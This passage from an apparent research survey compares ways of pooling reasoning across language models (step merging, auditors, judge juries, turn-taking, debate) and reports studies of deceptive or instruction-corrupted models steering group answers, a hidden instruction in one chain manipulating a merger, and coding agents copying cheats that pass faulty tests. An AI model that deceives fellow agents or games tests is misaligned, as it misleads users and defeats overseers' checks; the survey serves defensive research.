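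The method did best on questions that require expert knowledge, where correct chains tend to state the same facts and rules. It corrected 58 of the vote's mistakes on those questions and introduced 33 new ones. It did worse on logic questions whose right answer was "uncertain", correcting one mistake and introducing nine. Chains can reach that answer by many arguments, so they share fewer steps even when they are all sound.

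The method used about 65,100 tokens (pieces of text) per question, 4.1 times as many as voting and about twice as many as the two discussion methods. Extracting steps used half of them. With a smaller extractor, accuracy fell to 68.3 percent, below the 68.9 percent that voting scored on the same run.

The clearest benefit was to readers. Eighteen graduate students studied questions in three formats: the merged steps for the two leading answers, all 12 chains with a vote count, and a transcript of a discussion. They had to identify the main point behind the majority's answer and where the reasoning diverged.

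| Format | Correct responses | Median time per question | Median effort, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged steps | 82% | 3.4 minutes | 2.5 |
| Twelve chains and a vote count | 82% | 5.1 minutes | 4 |
| Discussion transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes | 3 |

Fourteen of the 18 students preferred the merged steps for future use. The time saved compared with reading the 12 chains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but the reduction in effort was. The students' task was to follow the reasoning, so the results don't show that merged steps help people notice when an answer is wrong.

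### When the chains share a mistake

Counting repeated steps has the same weakness as counting repeated answers. Suppose eight of 12 chains share a mistaken conclusion and the other four share the correct one. A vote favours the wrong answer by two to one. If both conclusions rest on facts with weight 1, the formula scores the wrong answer at 8/12 × 8/12 = 0.44 and the right one at 4/12 × 4/12 = 0.11, a lead of four to one. Each further step that the same chains share doubles the lead again. This is a realistic danger because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which is also why large panels of AI judges may be worth only two or three effective votes.

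Parulekar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give an example. A tax question depended on whether Alice was the daughter of the taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight of the 12 chains mistook Alice for the taxpayer, who was Bob, and answered wrongly. The other four correctly reasoned that Alice was the daughter of Bob's brother. The vote and the weighted steps both gave the wrong answer. But the merged record still contained the minority's argument, so a reader could find the disputed step and check it against the law.

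Yang and colleagues try to prevent repetition from counting as evidence. Their system, AgentAuditor, merges the chains into a tree. Starting from the first step, it compares each step with those that already follow the same point in the tree. If the step is similar enough to one of them, it joins that branch. Otherwise, it starts a new one. Wherever the tree divides, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch. It checks their facts, logic and assumptions, then chooses a branch to follow. The system can also keep more than one branch open in case an early choice is wrong.

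If the eight mistaken chains all take one branch and the four correct chains take another, the auditor has two arguments to compare. Its chance of choosing correctly depends on how well it can judge the disputed step, and the number of chains on each branch need not matter. In practice, the auditor sees how many chains support each branch, although it has instructions to ignore popularity. The researchers also trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches, balanced so that the more popular branch was not reliably the right one.

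The main tests used groups of three small models that had already discussed each question. Replacing the final vote with AgentAuditor raised accuracy by about 3.2 points on average. A separate test used models that answered independently, so it is closer to merging isolated chains of reasoning.

| Method | Multi-step questions | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| A judge reads the complete chains | 30.5% | 58.5% |
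| AgentAuditor without training | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor with training | 34.2% | 63.4% |

Comparing the chains where they diverged therefore worked better than having a judge read them in full, even without training. Some of the gain over voting may come from questions on which all three models gave different answers, so there was no majority.

An auditor that can overrule a wrong majority will sometimes overrule a right one. On grade-school word problems, AgentAuditor chose the correct answer in 65 percent of cases where only a minority had it, and rejected it in 2.7 percent of cases where the majority had it. At these rates, it beats voting if the minority is right at least once for every 24 times the majority is right. The strongest model tested gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points on these problems, because voting was already right more than 92 percent of the time.

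An auditor can choose a correct branch only if one of the models wrote it. In 83 percent of the vote's mistakes on the multi-step questions, none of the three models had given the right answer. The trained auditor corrected 65 percent of the remaining mistakes. If every chain contains the same mistake, the tree doesn't branch at that step, so the auditor never examines it. The auditor also usually came from the same model family as the models it judged, so it could accept mistakes they shared.

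The two methods used different models and questions, so their gains aren't directly comparable. But it makes sense that AgentAuditor gained more, because the weighting formula only reweights support already in the chains, while an auditor adds a new judgment about whether a step is correct.

### Pooling the defects that judges find

Independent reasoning can also come from several judges examining the same solution. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several models separately read a solution divided into numbered steps. Each model lists the defects it finds, with their locations, explanations, severity and supporting quotations. The system then combines the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, one model rereads the solution, checks every reported defect, merges duplicates and adds any defects the judges missed. In deliberation, the judges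 discuss their findings until a moderator ends the discussion and writes the final list.

The researchers tested the system on 200 solutions to advanced mathematics problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. Their main measure, balanced F1, combines the share of faulty steps a method finds with the share of sound steps it leaves unflagged, and has a maximum of 100. Using a panel of five open-weight models, they compared the two methods with simpler rules.

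| Method | Faulty steps found | Flagged steps that were faulty | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 50.3% | 85.0% | 65.4 |
| Majority vote on each step | 38.2% | 92.5% | 54.9 |
| Flag a step if any judge does | 78.5% | 74.2% | 79.4 |
| Consolidation | 71.3% | 82.9% | 79.3 |
| Deliberation | 77.4% | 78.3% | 80.8 |

Majority voting did worse than the best judge because the judges often found different faults. Flagging every step that any judge flagged recovered nearly all the benefit without using the judges' explanations. Overseers can use the same any-alarm rule with monitors. Deliberation scored 1.4 points higher, which is within its margin of error of about 3 points. The main advantage of consolidation and deliberation is that they produce a single list without duplicates, which is easier for a person or another model to use.

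Consolidation and deliberation improved scores even when the three judges were copies of the same model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Individually, the copies scored at most 69.3, but together they scored 80.3 with consolidation and 82.3 with deliberation. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9. Judging all 200 solutions with the three copies cost $6.50 with consolidation and $12.35 with deliberation, compared with $79.13 for Opus. On a second set of long solutions, deliberation among the three copies scored 61.5, compared with 58.4 for Opus and 61.8 for GPT-5.4.

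A further experiment by Wang and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain useful information. A model wrote 1,920 solutions to 30 competition problems, and a jury found defects in 877 of them. Of these, 57.6 percent already had the right answer. The model then tried the problems again. It was right 71.2 percent of the time when given only the locations of the defects, and 76.2 percent when also given an explanation of each defect and its severity.

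| Feedback for the second attempt | Wrong answers corrected, of 372 | Right answers spoiled, of 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations only | 146 | 27 |
| Locations, explanations and severity | 181 | 18 |

The 5-point gain is good evidence that reasons can help a model in ways that flags alone do not. It is weaker evidence that pooling reasons helps, because both kinds of feedback came from the jury, and an explanation from one good judge might have helped as much.

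### A corrupted extractor, merger or auditor

Any model that combines the reasoning can affect how every chain counts. In the weighting method, a program reads off the final answers, so a corrupted extractor or merger can't change how many chains support each one. It can still change the result by manipulating the steps. Suppose eight chains share a correct conclusion and four share a wrong one, so the weights are 0.44 and 0.11. If the merger treats the eight statements of the correct conclusion as eight different claims, each has a weight of only 1/12. The correct answer then gets 8/12 × 1/12 = 0.06 and loses to the wrong answer's 0.11. One corrupted merger can therefore reverse the outcome, while an attacker who corrupted chains instead would need at least two of the 12 to turn an eight-to-four vote into a tie.

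Something similar can happen by accident. In one logic question, seven chains answered "uncertain" and five answered "true". The merger grouped only three of the seven "uncertain" conclusions as the same claim but four of the five "true" ones, so "true" won. When Parulekar and colleagues skipped the language model's check and merged steps by similarity alone, accuracy fell from 69.9 to 67.5 percent, because steps with similar wording can make different claims.

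An attacker might be able to influence the merger without controlling it directly, by hiding an instruction in one chain. The extractor reads each chain separately, but the merger reads statements from several chains together, so an instruction that survives extraction could affect how the merger treats the other chains.

AgentAuditor could only choose among existing branches, so in the tests on independent chains it never gave a right answer that was missing from all three chains. An attacker who controlled the auditor would therefore also need at least one chain with the desired wrong answer. With three models, a corrupted auditor and one such chain are enough to overturn a two-to-one vote for the right answer.

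A corrupted consolidator could remove real defects from the jury's list or invent new ones. In deliberation, Wang and colleagues hide the solution from the moderator so that it can't easily become an extra judge. The moderator still writes the final list and chooses who speaks, and the researchers did not test whether hiding the solution makes it less biased. Even without corruption, replacing the model that combines the findings, while keeping the same judges and initial findings, changed balanced F1 by up to 3.7 points with deliberation and 6.4 with consolidation.

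An overseer can limit these risks by keeping the original chains and findings. A plain vote takes almost no extra computation once the chains exist, so the overseer can review the cases where the vote and the merged result disagree. A person can also check any serious defect that a judge reported but the final list omits. Readers also need the originals because a clear summary of the reasoning may differ from what the models wrote. In *Reasoning Consensus*, human checkers judged only 64 percent of the extracted steps to be fully supported by the original text, and another 32 percent to be partly supported.

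## When some of the models are corrupted

*The Consensus Trap* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how a vote can discard a decisive objection. In its example, a travel assistant asks five language models to recommend a hotel for a large group. Three of them have private instructions to recommend a sponsor's hotel, which has too few rooms. The other two notice the problem and recommend a different hotel, but are outvoted. If the models had shared their reasoning, the two honest ones could have pointed out the shortage of rooms. But the other three could have replied, truthfully or not, that the hotel had just opened an annex.

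### Why counting answers cannot defeat a corrupted majority

Counting the answers differently would not help the two honest models. Liu and colleagues consider every rule that uses only the final answers and treats all models and all answers alike. They assume that honest models give the right answer and that corrupted models all give the same wrong one. They prove that no such rule can meet two requirements together. The rule must choose the right answer more than half the time when fewer than half of the models are corrupted, and at least half the time when a bare majority is corrupted, such as three of five.

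The proof swaps the labels "right" and "wrong". Suppose three models answer A and two answer B. If A is right, only two models are corrupted, so the rule must choose A more than half the time. Now suppose B is right and the three models that answered A are corrupted. The ballots are the same, so the rule still chooses A more than half the time. It therefore chooses the right answer, B, less than half the time and fails to give the second kind of protection. The same argument works for larger groups.

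These demands are modest, since tossing a coin between the two answers gives the second kind of protection and narrowly misses the first. Always choosing the less popular answer would overrule the three corrupted models in the hotel example, but it would also overrule three honest models when two others are corrupted. The median of several judges' scores has a similar limit. To do better, an overseer needs more information, either about which models to trust or about the reasons for their answers.

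### Taking turns on one chain of reasoning

Liu and colleagues use the reasons by having the models write a single answer together. One model writes up to 100 tokens, the next reads the question and the text so far and continues it, and the models take turns in a fixed order until the answer is complete. This procedure doesn't require knowing which models are corrupted. If one model starts to recommend the sponsor's hotel, an uncorrupted model can write that the hotel has too few rooms, and every later model continues from a text that contains this objection. The group writes five answers this way and takes a majority vote among them, so it combines reasoning first and verdicts afterward.

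A corrupted member of a committee that votes on premises can only cast a false ballot on each one. Here, a corrupted model writes part of the argument. Whether the honest models prevail depends on how much each turn changes the text. Let R be the least that an honest turn improves it on average, and D the most that a corrupted turn worsens it on average. In a full round with two honest and three corrupted models, the text improves on average if

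2R > 3D.

More generally, it improves if the corrupted share of the group is below R/(R + D), which is more than half whenever R is larger than D. Liu and colleagues give an example with invented values of 0.952 for R and 0.420 for D. With two honest models and three corrupted ones, the round gains at least 1.90 and loses at most 1.26, for a net gain. With one honest model and four corrupted ones, it gains at least 0.952 but could lose as much as 1.68, so the gain might not make up for the loss.

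This condition mostly restates its assumption that honest turns help by some minimum amount, and an improvement in the average round doesn't guarantee a right final answer. The important question is whether honest turns have larger effects than corrupted ones, which Liu and colleagues measured on 32 algebra questions. After each turn, a model without the corrupting instruction scored how strongly the text supported the right answer over the wrong one. In the average round, the two honest turns together raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.70, and the three corrupted turns lowered them by 0.14. The net gain of 0.56 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.98) multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Rounds varied widely, and only 57 percent of them improved the text.

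When the researchers gave the scoring model the corrupting instruction too, the same texts showed almost no net gain. A correction that convinces an honest model may therefore have little effect on a corrupted one. The researchers also tested whether a corrupted model does less damage when it continues from an honest passage, but the sample was too small to tell.

### Results with one to four corrupted models

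The main experiments used five open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen series. Each group consisted of five copies of the same model. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems, two sets of logic puzzles and one set of puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them. One to four copies in each group received a milder or stronger private instruction favoring the same wrong answer. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the group took turns instead of voting on separate answers.

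| Corrupted models, of five | Milder instruction | Stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Two | +0.2 | −10.8 |
| Three | +28.0 | +29.3 |
| Four | +22.2 | +8.7 |

With the milder instruction, taking turns raised accuracy by an average of 25.1 points when most of the models were corrupted and by 0.1 points when a minority were. The largest gain came from Llama 3.3 on the object-tracking puzzles. With three corrupted copies, it solved 0.8 percent of the puzzles by voting and 89.1 percent by taking turns, close to the 94.3 percent it reached with five honest copies.

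The average of 0.1 includes large changes in both directions. With two corrupted copies, taking turns lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on algebra questions from 81.2 to 64.1 percent. It raised Qwen3's accuracy on one set of logic puzzles from 67.1 to 95.3 percent.

Some models also ignored the milder instruction. On the object-tracking puzzles, Llama 4 Scout was right 78.1 percent of the time even when all five copies had received the instruction. In these experiments, a "corrupted" model is one that received the instruction, whether or not it obeyed. With three corrupted copies, voting was still right 92.2 percent of the time and taking turns 89.8 percent.

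Under the stronger instruction, two corrupted copies often led the shared reasoning to a wrong answer, although the honest majority would usually have won a vote. This was the main weakness of taking turns. The worst case was Qwen2.5-Coder on simple logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 99.2 percent with voting to 60.9 percent with turns, even though any of the models could have checked the answers.

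Groups were about equally accurate whether an honest or a corrupted model wrote the final part, so the gains did not depend on an honest model having the last word. The honest models also didn't need to be the more capable ones. In a test on 72 questions, a group of three corrupted copies of a large Llama model and two honest copies of a much smaller one scored 18.1 percent by voting and 86.1 percent by taking turns. But in a group of five different models, accuracy fell from 87.5 to 81.9 percent when only the largest was honest.

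Adding votes helps only if the shared chains are right often enough. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 4 Scout with the stronger instruction and three corrupted copies. Voting among 40 separate answers lowered accuracy to 27.0 percent, from an average of 45.9 percent for a single answer. Voting among 40 shared chains raised accuracy to 72.8 percent, from 59.3 percent for a single chain. With four corrupted copies, adding chains lowered accuracy.

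The timing of the exchange mattered too. Liu and colleagues also tested a debate in which each model wrote a complete answer, read all five answers and revised its own before a vote. With the milder instruction and a corrupted majority, the debate was 4.0 points more accurate than voting without discussion. Taking turns from the beginning was 21.1 points more accurate than the debate, although the debate could use twice as much text. In a debate, the honest models face several finished arguments for the wrong answer before they can object to any. Having the models take turns writing the revised answers raised the debate's accuracy by 14.8 points.

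All these attacks used fixed instructions, and every question had an answer that the researchers could check. An attacker who adapted to the conversation might do more damage, for example by having a corrupted model invent an error in a sound step and "correct" it. The shared answer also ends when a model finishes it, so a corrupted model could try to finish it before anyone objects. Liu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and open-ended tasks to future work.

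### One deceptive model among several

In a Mixture of Agents, several models answer a question, and a second layer of models reads those answers and writes new ones. A final model reads these and writes the answer the user sees. This arrangement pools reasoning without a vote, so a deceptive model only has to convince the final model and doesn't need a majority.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a mixture with three models in each of the first two layers. One task used 500 difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages. The final model could not see the passage and relied on what the others wrote about it. In the most severe case, each of the other models saw only part of the passage. The mixture was right 92.8 percent of the time when all its members were honest. With one deceptive model in the second layer, accuracy fell to 44.3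 percent, close to the 37.9 percent that the final model scored with no help.

False information caused more of this loss than missing information did. Accuracy rose by 45 points when the researchers removed the deceptive model's text, even though this also left the final model without that model's part of the passage.

A single deceptive model did less harm when every member except the final model had the whole passage. Accuracy still fell from 97.4 to 87.8 percent with a medium-sized Llama as the final model, and from 98.2 to 71.8 percent with a small one. A vote would probably have avoided these losses, because the researchers had told the honest models the right answer and the two in the second layer could have outvoted the deceptive one.

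The other task used 805 open-ended requests. A grading model compared the mixture's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the researchers adjusted the results for length. The honest mixture won 49.2 percent of the comparisons. With one deceptive member, it won 37.9 percent, about the same as the final model alone (38.1 percent). On this task, a larger final model was no better at resisting deception. The final model could read the whole request this time, but an open-ended request rarely has one answer that a reader can verify.

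A deceptive model's position also affected how much harm it did. Wolf and colleagues placed three deceptive models in different parts of the mixture and gave the whole passage to every model except the final one.

| Position of the three deceptive models | They argue for a wrong answer | They also argue against the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first layer | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| One in the first layer, two in the second | 78.0% | 44.8% |
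| All in the second layer | 87.2% | 64.2% |

Deception did more damage farther from the final model. When all three deceptive models were in the first layer, the honest models in the second layer read only misleading accounts, and their own texts suffered even though they had the passage and knew the right answer. Deceptive models in the second layer read three honest accounts first, which made their texts less misleading. This supports the idea behind taking turns, that honest text can restrain a dishonest writer who has to build on it. But deceptive models can easily escape this restraint by ignoring what the others have written. When they did so, they caused more harm the closer they were to the final model.

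Wolf and colleagues tested several defenses against one deceptive model. One of the simplest worked best on the passage questions. A program sorts the second layer's texts into two groups by similarity in meaning and discards the smaller group.

| Defense | Accuracy on passage questions |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Tell the final model which texts are similar | 55% |
| Answer from different subsets of the texts, then vote | 61% |
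| Answer from different subsets, discard the smaller group of answers, then answer again | 80% |
| Discard the smaller group of texts | 82% |
| No deceptive model present | 92% |

The simple vote over subsets probably did poorly because the deceptive text appears in too many of them. Three texts form seven non-empty subsets, and each text appears in four of them. If the final model gives the deceptive text's answer whenever that text is included, the wrong answer wins four to three.

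On the open-ended requests, discarding the smaller group raised the win rate from 37.9 to 50.2 percent, slightly above the honest mixture's rate. But this defense amounts to a majority vote on which texts to read. If two of the three models in the second layer gave the same deceptive answer, the program would discard the honest text, and the final model would never receive the correction. The tests covered only one deceptive model, so they don't show what happens when the majority is deceptive.

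### Trusting models according to their record

Another defense gives more weight to models that have been reliable in the past. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start by giving every model the same credibility score. After each question, an AI judge grades the group's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each model contributed to it. A model's new score is its old score multiplied by

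1 + learning rate × contribution × grade.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the group gives a wrong answer that earns a grade of −1. If a model's score was 0.5, it falls to 0.35 if the model contributed 60 percent of the answer, but only to 0.475 if it contributed 10 percent. A trusted coordinator then uses the scores when it combines answers to later questions.

Using credibility scores avoids the limit on answer counting because the coordinator no longer treats all the models alike. In groups with two honest and three adversarial members, the scores usually made the coordinator more accurate. With one Qwen model on grade-school word problems, they raised accuracy from 65 to 75.5 percent. On multiple-choice questions about mathematics and statistics, the coordinator with these scores also beat majority voting.

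Majority voting did better than credibility scoring on the word problems, even though most of the models were adversarial. The models exchanged messages before voting, and adversarial models sometimes switched to the right answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that honest models may have persuaded them, or that the adversarial models may have been hiding their intentions after misleading the others. They attribute the weaker results of credibility scoring to the difficulty of judging which model contributed what to a long calculation.

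The scores are only as reliable as the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a much weaker judge, accuracy on the word problems fell by 54 percent. But, as they acknowledge, a judge that can reliably grade every answer might be able to do the task itself. An attacker could also answer honestly until it had earned a high score, then lie on the one question it was targeting.

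### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that share their work can pass on methods as well as arguments. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions told the agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents that cheated wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

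In the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' earlier programs, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted or rejected each one. When the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. The main experiments used one OpenAI model, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and both small open-weight models that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

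The cheat spread more when the system approved it, but rejection did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected program can still show an agent how to pass the faulty test, and no honest program in the record shows that.

Vaid also compared messages for and against cheating, using a record without labels. The cheater's endorsement made no difference: 53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 of 84 without it. In this setting, the example alone was enough to spread the cheat. A warning from an honest teammate reduced the number to 18, but the warning had to come before the system accepted the cheat. In another experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it.

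Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one neighbor who cheated, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the same problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. Copying may not explain all of this, because agents also cheated more often after seeing honest neighbors fail the test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

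Vaid planted the original cheat in most of these experiments. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, instead used agents that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and let other agents read their code. Their results show when cheating dies out. Suppose each agent reads k earlier programs that passed the tests. Let θ be its chance of producing a successful cheat when exactly one of those programs cheats, and u its chance of solving the problem when none does. While cheating is rare, each round multiplies its share of the passing programs by about

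kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.6 if agents solve 80 percent of problems honestly, so cheating dies out. If they solve only 30 percent honestly, the multiplier is about 1.7 and cheating grows. Honest solutions dilute the bad examples, but only on problems the agents can solve.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined several programs. One cheating agent and three honest ones each attempted a problem, then another honest agent read all four programs and their test results and wrote the final version. The final program almost never cheated when at least one honest program had passed the tests, and cheating occurred mainly when none had, especially with Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the final agent.

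Separate AI reviewers blocked most of the cheats, but they also rejected some genuine solutions. The tests were faulty, and most reviewers accepted more cheats when they knew that a program had passed them.

The models that were easiest to influence differed between the two studies. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 85 percent of its programs when Hu and colleagues showed it ten examples, while GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1 percent. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied the cheat and a newer Claude model did not. Susceptibility therefore seems to depend on the model's version and the kind of cheat as well as the developer.

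Evidence from real deployments is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which bad behavior seems to have spread among agents through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may mostly have encouraged agents that had begun to misbehave on their own.

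### When a correction can be checked

Sharing reasoning lets a minority persuade the other models, whether that minority is correct or deceptive. Under a majority vote, a minority can't change the group's answer. Suppose that with shared reasoning, a correct minority changes the answer with probability h and a deceptive minority does so with probability d. If corrupted minorities are 20 times as common as corrupted majorities, sharing reasoning improves accuracy only if h is more than 20 times d. If d were 5 percent, for example, an h of 90 percent would be too low.

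Taking turns falls well short of that ratio under the stronger instruction. It gained 29.3 points with three corrupted models and lost 10.8 with two. Considering only these two cases, it is worth using if having three corrupted models is at least 37 percent as common as having two. If each of the five models had the same independent chance of being corrupted, voting would be more accurate until that chance reached about 30 percent. This estimate uses the average changes for one to four corrupted models and ignores any difference when none or all of them are corrupted. In practice, corruption often has a common source, such as a document that several models read, which makes corrupted majorities more common than they would be if each model were corrupted independently.

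The best way to raise h relative to d is to let readers check what they are told. If one model corrects a sum, the next can redo the sum to see whether the correction is right. The final model in the passage experiment couldn't check what it was told because it couldn't see the passage, and without the passage a true account and an invented one can sound equally convincing. In the hotel example, a reader has to guess which of the five models to believe unless the reader can look up the number of rooms and the supposed annex in the booking system.

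The experiments do not isolate this effect. The mixture and the turn-taking groups also differed in models, questions and kind of deception, and Wolf and colleagues never tested how much giving the final model the passage would help. But the results from Hu and colleagues suggest the same effect, since the final agent almost always avoided the cheat when it had an honest program that passed the tests.

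An available check doesn't help if the models don't use it, as the losses on simple logic puzzles show. The check also has to measure the right thing. In Vaid's experiments, the faulty test rejected every correct program and accepted the cheating ones, so agents who relied on it had a reason to follow the cheater. The honest teammates' warnings worked because they pointed out that the test was wrong.

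At least one model also has to be able to write the correction. When all five copies of Llama 3.3 received the milder instruction, they solved none of the object-tracking puzzles, although any honest copy could have checked the answers.

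## Debate between models

Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In a group debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. In a judged debate, two models argue about one claim, and a judge that may be less capable than either decides which is right.

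### Debating and then voting

*Debate or Vote*, by Choi, Zhu and Li, separates the effect of the debate from that of the final vote by also counting the votes before the models read each other's answers. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks) and human preferences between AI responses. The table gives average accuracy.

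| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, every agent reads all the answers | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, every agent reads all the answers | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, each agent reads only some answers | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, a central agent merges the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting accounts for most of the gain over a single agent, and on average, more rounds of debate lowered accuracy. The averages exaggerate the harm, because Qwen's entire deficit relative to voting came from arithmetic and word problems. On arithmetic, voting alone was right 99 percent of the time and two rounds of full debate 76 percent. On the other five benchmarks, the same debate scored about one point above voting for Qwen and about one point below it for Llama. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting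 were within two points of each other on all four benchmarks tested.

Some earlier results favoring debate may have come from how researchers extracted the answers. On the word problems, debate led voting by 75.3 to 67.0 percent when an older program extracted the answers. Voting led by 94.0 to 88.7 percent when the agents had to write their final answers in a fixed format.

### Why the average belief stays level

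Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model. Each agent puts some weight on every possible answer, and gives an answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. The agent then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

Suppose three agents each put a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60 percent of the time. After one exchange, each agent has added three answers to its weights, raising their total from 5 to 8.

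| Right answers in the exchange | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Two | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| One | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| None | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 60 percent. Right and wrong answers arrive, on average, in the same proportions as the weights the agents already had, so the exchange can raise or lower beliefs but doesn't change them on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

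The theorem is about each agent's belief, so the accuracy of the majority vote can still change. In this example, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time before the agents exchange answers and 64.2 percent afterward. All three have read the same answers by then, so their errors are correlated and voting helps less.

The proof requires an agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds if all the agents start identical and read everyone, but it can fail if, for example, three agents are connected in a line and the two at the ends never see each other's answers. In the experiments, average accuracy changed little between rounds on most benchmarks, as the theoretical model predicts. But on formal logic, the Qwen agents' accuracy fell steadily from 49.4 percent in the first round to 40.5 percent in the fifth.

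The model leaves out the agents' reasons, and its result may not hold once they are included. If right answers come with more convincing arguments and so add 2 to the weight instead of 1, the agents' average chance of being right rises from 60 to 66.3 percent in one exchange. If wrong answers are more convincing and add 2, it falls to 53.5 percent.

*Debate or Vote* tested the effect of favoring correct updates by making any agent that gave the right answer keep it in later rounds. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy to 82.9 percent, well above voting, but an overseer could do this only by already knowing the answers. In more practical versions, agents kept an answer that matched the majority or sometimes adopted the majority's answer. These versions raised average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3 to about 76 percent, still slightly below voting without debate.

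Other researchers look for a usable sign that an answer is right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift toward the right answer if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents whose training has made them better at criticizing what they read. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports debates that depart from the martingale in practice, including one setting in which debate beat voting.

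*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a theorem that seems to contradict it. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that debate is more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. They assume that at least one initial response comes from a correct understanding of the task, and that agents can tell from a response which understanding produced it. Their agents therefore learn from each other's reasoning, while those in the martingale model only count answers. But a supporting theorem shows only that one sound response is better than none, and that response may still lose to several persuasive wrong ones. In their experiments, debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 77.8 to 81.8 percent on one set of judging tasks, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 81.8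 to 74.0 percent on a set of reasoning problems.

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, had used a similar framework to prove a more pessimistic result. As more agents give similar responses, those responses come to outweigh all the others and even the question itself. When many agents share a misconception, debate tends to spread it, and adding agents with similar training data is unlikely to help.

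### Facts that disappear in discussion

A group can also lose information during discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 issues in the news. GPT-5 divided the background of each case into short facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position of yes or no, and the agents then discussed the case for three rounds.

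Before the discussion, the agents' statements together contained nearly all the critical facts. After three rounds on the news issues, in which every agent read all the others' statements, the statements contained 72 percent of these facts for Qwen 3.5, 65 percent for Gemini 3 and 32 percent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 agents lost only about a fifth of the critical facts over three rounds without interaction, so most of their loss in the discussion came from the interaction.

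The surviving facts were more general than the lost ones. Losing details matters when a conclusion depends on one, such as the matching file names that revealed the stolen customer database. A group that remembered only that the agent had copied, compressed and uploaded some files would have missed the theft.

In another test, Wan and colleagues used uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After group discussion, 19.2 percent of the judgments were wrong. The test left out cases that the single model had misjudged, so it could not detect improvements. Some of these judgments might also have changed if the single model had tried again. The result is evidence that discussion can turn correct judgments into wrong ones, but not that it lowers accuracy overall.

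Mixing models from three companies slowed the loss of facts. Such groups kept 60 percent of the critical facts on the news issues, compared with 36 percent for groups of three GPT versions. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreements but barely reduced the loss of facts. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of the evidence, which would let agents reach agreement without repeating every fact.

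### Equal amounts of computing

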